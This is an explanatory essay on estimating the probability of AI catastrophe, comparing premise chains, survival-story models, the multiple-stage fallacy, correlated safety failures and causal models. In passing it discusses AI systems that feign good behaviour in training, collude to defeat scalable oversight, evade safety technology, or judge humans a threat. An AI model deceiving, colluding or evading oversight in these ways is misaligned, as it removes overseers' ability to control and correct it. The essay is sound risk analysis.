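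The three-premise version was more useful for comparing his views with someone else's. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%. His total was 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's, which rounds to 5%. The totals alone don't show where the two men disagreed. Soares's credence was 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first premise, 2.7 times for the second and 4.75 times for the third. They therefore disagreed only mildly about whether anyone would build such systems by 2070, much more about how hard it is to make the systems safe, and most of all about whether unsafe ones would end in catastrophe.

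### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what could save humanity over the next few thousand years. They describe four survival stories and raise difficulties for each.

In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent anyone from building AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such barriers exist, since AI systems could help design better ones. Even systems no smarter than people might be dangerous if millions of them ran large parts of the economy and controlled weapons. Evidence that progress will slow over the next few decades doesn't help much when the question concerns millennia.

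In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into such systems. Governments and companies would first have to agree that the danger is real, and each would then be tempted to continue the research to gain an advantage. A serious accident might persuade them to stop. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors, but neither precedent comes close to showing that a ban could last a thousand years.

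In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity. They could be indifferent to people rather than benevolent. One difficulty is that companies want AI workers that help them beat rivals, so developers will build systems that serve some people at the expense of others. Another is that almost any goal requires resources that people also want. Indifference also might not last, because if an AI system left for space, its makers would go back to work on one they could use.

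In the oversight story, some powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks would accumulate over thousands of years and that dangerous abilities would sometimes advance faster than the means of controlling them.

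If these are the only ways to survive, humanity is destroyed exactly when all four fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the four stories in order, the chain rule gives:

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. Their table applies the formula to five imaginary people. The first four rows give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

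| | Strong optimist | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.0001 | 0.6561 | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 0.4788 |

Each figure in the bottom row is found by subtracting each number above it from 1 and multiplying the results. For the alignment fan, this gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The paper's caption describes a product of the successes, but the figures are correctly calculated as products of the failures. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. They put this person's P(doom) at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

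### How disagreements compound

The pessimist thinks each of the four layers is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the ratio between the two people's chances of survival, which are about 34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist, a factor of only about three.

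Smaller disagreements compound too. Someone who gives every story a 60% chance of success gets a P(doom) of 2.6%, while someone who gives every story 75% gets 0.4%, less than a sixth as much. Disagreements compound this way only when one person is consistently more hopeful than the other, so estimates that differ by a factor of thousands require a difference in outlook that affects every answer. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan disagree about all four stories, but their P(doom) estimates differ only by a factor of 2.2, because the cultural plateau fan is more hopeful about a ban and less hopeful about everything else.

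Cappelen and colleagues conclude that moderate views make it hard to avoid a significant risk (5% or more). Suppose humanity has at most an 80% chance of surviving through one of the two plateaus. That leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep P(doom) below 5%, a person has to believe that alignment or oversight would then have at least a 75% chance of saving humanity, which Cappelen and colleagues call quite a strong attitude.

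The arithmetic is right, but the attitude is less demanding than it sounds. If two layers each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%. For two plateaus at 55% each, it is about 80%. Someone who gives each of the four stories only a 53% chance of success gets a P(doom) just under 5%, and at 70% each it falls to 0.8%. But someone who accepts the objections to a technical plateau and gives it only 10% has to give each of the other three about 62% to stay below 5%.

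A mildly hopeful person can therefore use the formula without accepting a 5% risk. That conclusion depends on how much the difficulties with each story should lower its probability. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in their reply to critics that their objections to alignment make it less probable but do not prove it will fail. Even so, the model makes the danger hard to dismiss, because getting P(doom) down to 0.1% takes about 82% confidence in every layer, or near-certainty about one.

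### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

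*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses this case to explain the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. According to the entry, 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015. Silver could have reached the same total by giving Trump a 40% chance at each of the first four stages and 87% at each of the last two. He more likely erred by assuming that if Trump passed four stages, he would still have only an even chance at the next one.

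Passing an early stage is evidence that a candidate will pass later ones. Suppose that half of all candidates are strong and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other half are weak and have a 10% chance. An observer who can't tell them apart should give a candidate a 50% chance of passing the first stage. A candidate who passes is probably strong, so the estimate should rise to 82% for the second stage and, if the candidate keeps passing, to about 90% by the fourth. The chance of passing all six stages is 27%, but an observer who kept using 50% would get 1.6%. Nearly everyone who multiplies probabilities knows this in principle, but Yudkowsky argues that people who imagine a surprising success change their minds much less than they would if they saw it happen.

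Arbital lists other ways that multiplying stages can go wrong, and Yudkowsky calls the whole approach a "doomed methodology". An estimator may treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Ten steps that each deserve 95% have a joint probability of 60%, but an estimator who gives each a more modest-sounding 80% gets 11%. Anyone who wants a low answer also has a motive to add stages.

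The Trump case suggests checking a chain by supposing that its first half has come true and seeing whether the remaining figures still look right. Carlsmith's last three credences multiply to about 25%, which is the chance he gave catastrophe by 2070 if companies can build these systems, have strong reasons to do so and find safe ones much harder to build. This is defensible because he expected people to respond to early failures, but it is much more contentious than his overall estimate of about 5%.

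### Which way the bias runs

Reluctance to sound confident lowers P(doom) when it is calculated from a destruction story, as in Carlsmith's framework, and raises it when it is calculated from survival stories, as in that of Cappelen and colleagues. With a destruction story, a high P(doom) requires confidence in every premise, so someone who believes each of four premises at 95% but modestly says 80% lowers the total from 81% to 41%. With survival stories, a very low P(doom) requires confidence in survival, so someone who trusts each of four layers at 95% but modestly says 80% raises P(doom) from 0.0006% to 0.16%, which is 256 times as much.

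In both frameworks, a longer list can lower P(doom) but cannot raise it, because each added premise or layer of safety multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. This gives optimists a motive to list many survival stories and pessimists a motive to list few.

Adding steps raises P(doom) when humanity has to pass every one of them to survive. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of surviving superintelligent AI through 2026, then through 2027, and so on for a century. If each year seems 99% safe, multiplying gives a 37% chance of surviving them all. But people who had lived safely alongside such systems through 2092 would know a lot about them, so 99% might be far too low for 2093.

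Cappelen and colleagues' argument against oversight has a similar form, since it relies on small risks that accumulate over thousands of years. Their partial answer is that developers will keep building more powerful systems, so a safe record with old systems is a poor guide to new ones. How fast the risks accumulate depends on how poorly that record predicts the safety of new systems.

### In defence of splitting the question

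The worst example Yudkowsky gave of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no other route to revival that was likely enough to matter. He said he wanted cryonics to work and wasn't looking for a low answer, and that before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

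Kaufman conceded that it is hard to absorb several imagined surprises at once, and that this makes such forecasts less trustworthy. A commenter in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online discussion of the dispute, doubted that anyone could properly condition each of roughly 30 events on all the earlier ones. The commenter also noted that the name could mean either that splitting a question is itself a fallacy or only that people make certain mistakes when they do it. The first reading is wrong, because the chain rule of probability makes splitting valid. The second is a claim about how people behave, and two examples chosen because they seemed to go wrong can't show how common the mistakes are.

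Kaufman offered a counterexample from business, where companies predict how many people will complete a process, such as a purchase, by estimating what share will get through each step. He reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can measure those shares and later compare its prediction with actual sales. Nobody can do either for the steps to an AI catastrophe, so the method's success in business is only limited evidence that it works for AI risk.

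Cappelen and colleagues liken their method to Fermi estimation, in which people estimate an unfamiliar quantity by multiplying rough guesses about its parts. This works well when the errors are unrelated. Suppose each of four guesses is wrong by a factor of two and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The product is then right 37.5% of the time, wrong by a factor of four half the time, and wrong by a factor of 16 one time in eight. If all four err in the same direction, the product is always wrong by a factor of 16. Yudkowsky's charge is, in effect, that errors about the stages of an argument usually run in the same direction.

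Carlsmith replies that a bias in one method does not make another method better. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and a person who forecasts the outcome directly may overlook how many. Psychologists have documented this opposite error as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Even Harms, who thinks the multiple-stage fallacy is a serious danger, agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good.

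The same issue arose when the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five ways catastrophe might be avoided and gave them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each conditional on the earlier ones failing. That leaves a 2.6% chance of catastrophe (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). He denied committing the fallacy, arguing that, unlike in Trump's case, getting past the early steps to catastrophe would not make the later ones nearly certain. If developers didn't get safe AI by default, for instance, they might still find a better technique for making it safe.

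Harms replied that calling the probabilities conditional does not make them conditional. His more concrete objection was that the five stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient AI to commit a horrific act. The blogger had considered that possibility separately and given it 8%, about three times the 2.6% he got by multiplying his five stages. Quoting 2.6% as his P(doom) would therefore leave out most of the danger he saw.

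### A lower bound and an upper bound

An estimator can include more than one route by adding them up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with a chain that branches:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. The takeover can end in doom because the AI is misaligned (p₃) or, if it is not, because people cannot correct it (p₄). The second route includes the factor (1 − p₃) to avoid counting misaligned cases twice. With illustrative values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, the first route contributes 12% and the second 5.6%, for a total of 17.6%. Some routes to doom may still be missing, however many branches the estimator adds.

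In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), a commentary on the survival-stories model, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a way to live with incomplete lists. Leaving out a destruction story makes P(doom) too low, and leaving out a survival story makes it too high. Dung therefore suggests using both methods and treating the results as limits:

P(at least one listed destruction story happens) ≤ P(doom) ≤ P(every listed survival story fails)

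The left side holds because every destruction story ends in doom, so doom is at least as likely as at least one of those stories happening. The right side holds because any survival story that succeeds prevents doom, so doom requires them all to fail. Carlsmith had already described his figure as a lower bound, and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world of many superhuman AI systems, none of which can take control because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their result is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high.

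Dung adds that comparing the two methods can reveal errors. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. For example, Carlsmith's six credences imply a risk of at least 5% by 2070, while the strong optimist's figures imply at most 0.01% over thousands of years. If both calculations use the same definition of catastrophe, one person can't consistently accept both, because a catastrophe by 2070 also falls within the longer period. If two people hold these views, the conflict shows only that they disagree.

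Dung claims that the combined method can justify a range for the risk even if important stories are missing. The inequalities allow for missing stories, but they assume that the probabilities of the listed stories are right. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of failure for each of the four safety layers, but an estimator uses 25%. The estimator's upper bound is then 0.4% when it should be 6.25%, so the true risk could be well above the estimator's bound. An estimator who treats connected failures as unrelated can also set the bound too low, even with the right probability for each layer.

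Lower bounds can also be wrong. Carlsmith's chain gives estimates from about 1% with his low inputs to about 40% with his high ones. Such an estimate is a lower bound only if the credences behind it are sound. If the right credences multiply to 1% and no other route adds much, his 5% is an overestimate, no matter how many other catastrophe scenarios he left out.

Dung also expects the range to narrow as researchers examine more scenarios, and more concrete ones. The calculated range will narrow, because each new destruction scenario raises the lower bound and each new survival scenario reduces the upper one. But the new bounds may be wrong, because people find it hard to distinguish a 1% probability from a 0.01% one. If researchers give each of twenty far-fetched destruction scenarios a 1% chance of happening if the earlier ones do not, the lower bound rises to 18%. If the correct figure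 for each was 0.01%, the bound should have been 0.2%.

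## Testing for dependence and feedback between the steps

Critics of linear models often conflate two objections. The first is that estimators misjudge how likely a step is given that the earlier steps have happened. Better conditional probabilities would correct this. The second is that a fixed sequence leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as a slow collapse that none of the listed layers would prevent. To correct this, the estimator has to change the model itself.

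### A shared cause of failure

Suppose making AI safe is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Each of four safety layers fails with probability 0.9 if it is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. In either case, the layers fail independently of one another.

Across both worlds, each layer fails half the time. Someone who treated the failures as unrelated would multiply 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and get 0.0625. The true probability is the average of the results for the two worlds:

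P(all four fail) = 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328

That is more than five times as high, and almost all of it comes from the hard world.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the estimator learns from each failure. Nine out of ten failures of the first layer happen in hard worlds, so after one failure the probability that the world is hard is 0.9. The second layer then fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

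| Layer | Chance that the world is hard, given the earlier failures | Chance that this layer fails | Chance that every layer so far fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Second | 90% | 0.82 | 0.410 |
| Third | 98.8% | 0.89 | 0.365 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.328 |

The arithmetic of the strong and weak candidates in the Trump example also applies to failures of safety. The moderate optimist in the survival-story table, who gives every layer an even chance and gets 6.25%, is right to do so if learning that three layers had failed wouldn't change their estimate for the fourth. But 6.25% doesn't follow just from thinking that each layer has an even chance on its own. Four layers that each fail half the time could all fail together with any probability from 0 to 50%, depending on how the failures are related.

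An estimator can name the shared cause, estimate the risk separately for each state it could be in, and average the results, weighted by the probability of each state, instead of imagining three failures in a row and then judging a fourth. This also shows how much the estimate depends on each belief. If the hard world had only a 20% chance, the estimate would fall from 33% to 13%. If the two worlds were equally likely but differed less, with failure rates of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 7.8%, not far above the figure for unrelated failures.

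Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that the challenges to each survival story are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. A scientific barrier and an international ban would indeed fail for different immediate reasons. But the failures could share a cause, because rapid AI progress could overcome the scientific barrier, leave governments too little time to agree on a ban, and outpace research on alignment and oversight. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also concede in the same paper that their challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, because AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control.

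Dependence can also reduce the risk. If two layers each fail half the time, but the second fails only 30% of the time after the first has failed, both fail 15% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. Carlsmith suggested a similar effect, in which frightening early incidents would lead to recalls and bans. An estimator therefore can't correct for dependence just by raising every answer.

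The case that failures are shared is strongest for technical safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines defence in depth, the strategy that the Swiss cheese model illustrates. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

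Even a rare shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 1% of the time some condition makes all ten techniques fail at once, and that otherwise they fail independently, with each technique's overall failure rate still 10%. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if all failures were independent.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or AI systems that learn early in training to feign good behaviour. The three cheapest techniques are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. The last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and the first to five of them. A more promising pair is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge,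 and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. These two share only one vulnerability, which is that a system trained to behave well may generalise dangerously to new situations. Six of the seven techniques have this vulnerability.

This is evidence that the failures are related, but it doesn't show how strongly. Dung and Mai give no probabilities for the conditions, and two techniques can share five weaknesses that rarely matter. They call the analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are uncertain. For example, in iterated amplification, a person splits a task into parts for weaker AI systems to solve. Dung and Mai mark this technique as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in the table, but warn of both in the text.

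### Grossi's argument from indifference

Grossi argues that even someone with no information about the layers should give a P(doom) above 6.25%. He starts from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. This gives each layer a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

He then divides oversight into two kinds. People would probably use AI to monitor very powerful AI, and he assumes that this works only if AI is aligned. Other kinds of oversight do not rely on AI. Being indifferent between the two, he gives each half of oversight's 50%. Once alignment has failed, AI-based oversight is useless, so the chance that oversight succeeds falls to 25% and the chance that it fails rises to 75%:

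0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Next he adds a third kind of oversight, which relies on a ban on powerful AI. If all three kinds are equally likely, oversight has only a third of its original 50% chance of success when both the ban and alignment have failed. It then fails with probability 83.3%, and P(doom) is 10.4%.

Grossi describes the first change as roughly a 33% increase, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%. (The lower figure is a third less than the higher one, which may explain the slip.)

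A more serious problem is that the answer depends on how Grossi divides up the possibilities. Suppose he had split AI-free oversight into human inspection and physical off switches, and treated those and AI-based oversight as three equally likely kinds. Two thirds of the original 50% would remain after alignment failed, and P(doom) would be 8.3%. If he had split AI-based oversight in two instead, only a third would remain and P(doom) would be 10.4%. The estimate changes in both cases without any new evidence about AI. With enough subdivisions of either kind, the method can give almost any answer between 6.25% and 12.5%. Grossi acknowledges in a footnote that the principle of indifference is controversial.

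The premises also conflict. Grossi assumes that AI-based oversight succeeds exactly when AI is aligned, so its chance of success must be 50% once both plateaus have failed. But his equal division of oversight between AI-based and AI-free methods gives it only 25%. If he sets the chance of success at 50% both for AI-based oversight and for oversight of every kind combined, AI-free methods add nothing, so oversight always fails when alignment fails and P(doom) is 12.5%. If he instead gives AI-free oversight its own 50% chance of success when AI is misaligned, P(doom) returns to 6.25%.

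AI-based oversight would probably also retain some use after alignment has failed, because the failure can leave some powerful systems dangerous and others trustworthy. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues point to research on scalable oversight, in which developers use each aligned system to test the safety of a more capable one. This method would fail if the systems colluded, but one system's misalignment doesn't guarantee collusion.

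Grossi's calculation is wrong, but his warning is still valid. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance while assuming trustworthy AI monitors has to estimate it again without them before applying it to the case where alignment has failed. His story of a castaway illustrates this better than the indifference argument does. Two companies might send a rescue boat, but the second may learn of the castaway only from the first company's boat. Suppose the first boat comes half the time, and the second comes 80% of the time if the first does and 20% if it doesn't. Each boat still comes half the time overall, but the chance that neither comes is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, instead of the 25% it would be if the boats came independently. The increase comes from how the companies communicate, and an estimator would need to know the same kind of fact about alignment and oversight.

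### Safety as a property of the whole system

Good conditional probabilities account for connections between the layers on a list, but not for interactions outside it. This is why Grossi argues that safety is a property of the whole system, a view he takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues also cite Leveson in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) when they warn against assessing each component alone.

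System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on this view, treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe in certain circumstances, including actions that come too late. Such actions can cause an accident even when no component has broken.

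Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company releasing a language model. Software checks the model's outputs against company policy, and a human team monitors the model after release. A user disguises a request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, the software approves it, and the team intervenes too late. Suppose the software wrongly approves 1% of such requests and the team detects 95% of these mistakes. Multiplying 1% by the 5% that the team misses suggests that 0.05% of the requests succeed. But if half of the team's detections come after the user has the instructions, the team prevents only 47.5% of the harm, and 0.525% of the requests succeed, over ten times as many. The 95% detection rate is accurate, but it includes detections that come too late to prevent harm.

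*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's approach to cases where people lose control of a system with an AI component. It argues that these cases point to features likely to contribute to a broader loss of control over AI. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a badly designed control system differs from an AI that is trying to escape control.

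Analysts can use STPA to find dangerous interactions, but not to estimate how probable those interactions are. Leveson's view is therefore a strong reason to distrust a product of separately measured failure rates, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe has no probability, or that someone who has studied the interactions can't make a reasonable guess at it.

### Attempts at safety that change later risks

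Grossi objects that the survival-story model hides option uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of an available action. An attempt to build one layer may change the others even if it fails.

Grossi's first example is nuclear power. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned people against reactors. One might argue that the resulting loss of research funding delayed safer designs, so countries kept running older, riskier reactors. Fear of an accident would then have made an accident more likely. Grossi calls this kind of effect reflexivity, because people's assessment of a risk changes the risk.

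He imagines a similar sequence for AI. An alarming incident leads governments to attempt a ban, and funding for AI research disappears. A powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and human overseers don't understand it because their methods are out of date. In another version, the system studies the historical record, sees that people tried to prevent its existence and concludes that they are a threat. This version is less convincing as an argument about bans, since an AI could reach the same conclusion about people who had never attempted a ban but could still switch it off.

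A forecaster can fit the failed ban into the chain rule by estimating how likely oversight is to fail in a world where a ban may have been tried and abandoned. But that estimate averages over worlds with and without an attempt, so a government can't use it to decide whether to attempt a ban. Suppose extremely powerful AI is technically possible. If nobody attempts a ban, there is a 40% chance that alignment and oversight both fail. If governments attempt a ban and it collapses, the chance is 60%. With a 20% chance that the ban holds, attempting it gives a risk of 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, which is higher than the 40% risk without an attempt. An analyst who ignored the feedback would calculate 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, and recommend the ban. If the 40% and 60% figures are right, attempting a ban reduces the risk only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of holding.

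A failed ban could also lower the later risk by delaying powerful AI and leaving behind inspectors, safety rules and international contacts. If it lowered that risk from 40% to 30%, the same attempt would cut the total risk to 24%. In Grossi's own scenario, AI arrives more slowly after the failed ban, and he doesn't explain why overseers couldn't use the extra time. His cases show that the effect of a failed ban matters, but they don't establish whether it raises or lowers the later risk.

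Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe another interaction in their original paper. In their hypothetical example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI research, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. The early success of oversight prevents an accident that might have led to a ban, which reverses the order in their formula, where the ban comes before oversight. They also note that the best measure for choosing a strategy may be the probability of doom given that strategy, not the overall probability. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they do not propose causing accidents, only preparing to use any that occur to build support for a ban.

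### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some routes to catastrophe have no single moment at which a layer fails. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk decisive if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. A risk is accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

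Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments and criminals exploit networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust official information can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A more resilient world might have recovered from the same attack.

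In a decisive catastrophe, one system causes damage that spreads almost everywhere at once. In Kasirzadeh's alternative, many systems do local damage, which spreads through particular parts of the economy, politics and the military and then combines. She draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce effects that none would produce alone. A central idea is the tipping point, where a small extra push causes a sudden, large change.

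Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites the rapid worldwide disruption caused by Covid. This connectedness explains why a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. She also gives no probability for her scenario, and its many vivid details may make it seem more likely than it is, through the conjunction fallacy. The scenario is better evidence that a linear model can omit a type of risk than that the omitted risk is large.

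In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies the distinction to the four survival stories. She argues that even if a technical plateau holds, widespread use of weaker AI could make institutions fragile enough to collapse. Similarly, financial crises come from connected banks that have gradually lost their ability to absorb shocks, not from a single bank taking control of the world economy.

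Accumulative risk also makes a ban less likely to arrive in time. Vredenburgh points out that while banks were reducing their cash reserves, a bank that ran short could still borrow from another. Small failures therefore didn't cause enough harm to bring stricter regulation, and the system seemed sound until its reserves fell too low. If AI makes society fragile in the same way, no serious accident may alarm governments until it is too late. She suggests measuring fragility directly, as central banks now do with stress tests that simulate sudden shocks to banks.

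Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include gradual harm because it covers thousands of years. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, they would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so the world would never have reached a technical plateau as Cappelen and colleagues define it. They add that speed and outcome are separate questions, since AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then kill everyone at once.

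This reply keeps the formula consistent but makes a technical plateau less likely, because AI progress must now stall at a level that can't ruin humanity even over thousands of years. Someone who sees a 50% chance of a stall, and a 20% chance that stalled AI would cause a gradual collapse, should give a technical plateau a probability of only 40%.

The later layers also fit gradual harm poorly. Oversight targets systems whose goal is to destroy humanity, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario no system needs to have that goal. Each system may do what its owner wants while their combined effects weaken society, so overseers looking for a hostile system will not find one to disable.

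Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge ways to fail that their model doesn't cover. The United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build powerful AI before either has built it. A technical plateau could then hold without saving anyone. If catastrophe is certain when all four stories fail but possible even when one succeeds, the formula needs another term:

P(doom) = P(all four fail) + P(at least one succeeds) × P(doom | at least one succeeds)

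If there is a 2% chance of doom even when at least one of the four layers succeeds, the moderate optimist's estimate rises from 6.25% to 8.1%, while the strong optimist's rises about 200-fold, from 0.01% to about 2%. Lower estimates are more sensitive to routes to catastrophe that the four layers would not block. Dung's upper bound also holds only if every survival story guarantees survival.

### Models that include causes and feedback

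Analysts can draw the connections in a Bayesian network. Each node represents an event or quantity, and arrows run from causes to the things they directly affect. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the state of its causes. A network for the hard and easy worlds has one node for the difficulty of AI safety and an arrow from it to each of the four layers. The analyst needs nine probabilities, one for the difficulty and two for each layer. Without this structure, the analyst would need 15 to cover every combination of success and failure across the four layers.

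The network also shows how one piece of evidence affects several layers. Suppose researchers run a safety trial on AI systems. The systems fail it 90% of the time in a hard world and 10% of the time in an easy one. Before the trial, P(doom) is 33%. If the systems pass, the chance of a hard world drops to 10% and P(doom) to 6.6%. If they fail, P(doom) rises to 59%. Someone who had written down four unrelated probabilities of 0.5 would have no rule for revising them after the trial.

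Researchers have begun to use Bayesian networks for narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to represent scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks, partly to make its assumptions clear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends them for unprecedented events because they do not require a history of catastrophes. Someone still has to supply a probability for every node, however, and without such a history these probabilities usually come from experts.

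*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to compare Bayesian networks with scenario-based models. An analyst using a scenario-based model starts with a specific attack, such as a criminal group breaking into a company, and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows. Historical data provide a baseline, and experts then judge how far AI would change each figure. The method is useful for finding the step where a defence would help most. An analyst can also combine the two approaches by representing a scenario as a network.

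Most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so uncertainty about its ability affects every step of an attack. But modelling every connection quickly becomes impractical. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. Estimating them all from poor data can add more uncertainty than it removes.

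Touzet and colleagues describe two other tools for modelling dependence. A copula is a mathematical function that joins the separate probability distributions of several quantities, so an analyst can make them rise and fall together without specifying what causes what. A Markov chain makes each step depend on the one before and, in its simplest form, ignores everything earlier, which can be a serious omission. In the hard and easy worlds, a layer fails 82% of the time if the previous one has failed. A simple Markov chain would therefore put the probability of all four layers failing at 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82, or 27.6%, because it leaves out the further evidence that two or three failures provide.

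In a standard Bayesian network, no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. An analyst who wants to show that accidents lead to bans, and that bans affect later accidents, therefore has to create a separate node for each variable in each period, such as a year. Ten variables over twenty years would require 200 nodes. Jackson and colleagues say that this is technically possible but greatly increases the number of inputs. They also mention agent-based models, which simulate the decisions of many individual actors, such as attackers who change tactics when defenders do.

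Kasirzadeh proposes testing accumulative risk with system dynamics, in which a computer repeatedly updates quantities that affect one another. In a toy version, society's resilience starts at its maximum of 100 points. Each year AI disruptions remove 4 points, and institutions restore 5% of whatever resilience remains. At 100 points institutions can restore 5 points, more than the disruptions remove, but below 80 they restore less than 4, so resilience keeps falling. A single shock that removes 15 points leaves 85, and society recovers fully in about 29 years. But if a second shock of the same size comes ten years after the first, resilience drops to 73 and then declines to zero over about 50 years.

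Multiplying the probabilities of the two shocks would miss this, because the outcome depends on the time between them. But the simulation's result is sensitive to the assumed repair rate. If institutions restored 4.5% a year instead of 5%, the tipping point would be about 89 points and a single shock would cause a collapse. Nobody has measured society's repair rate, and it isn't clear that one number could describe it.

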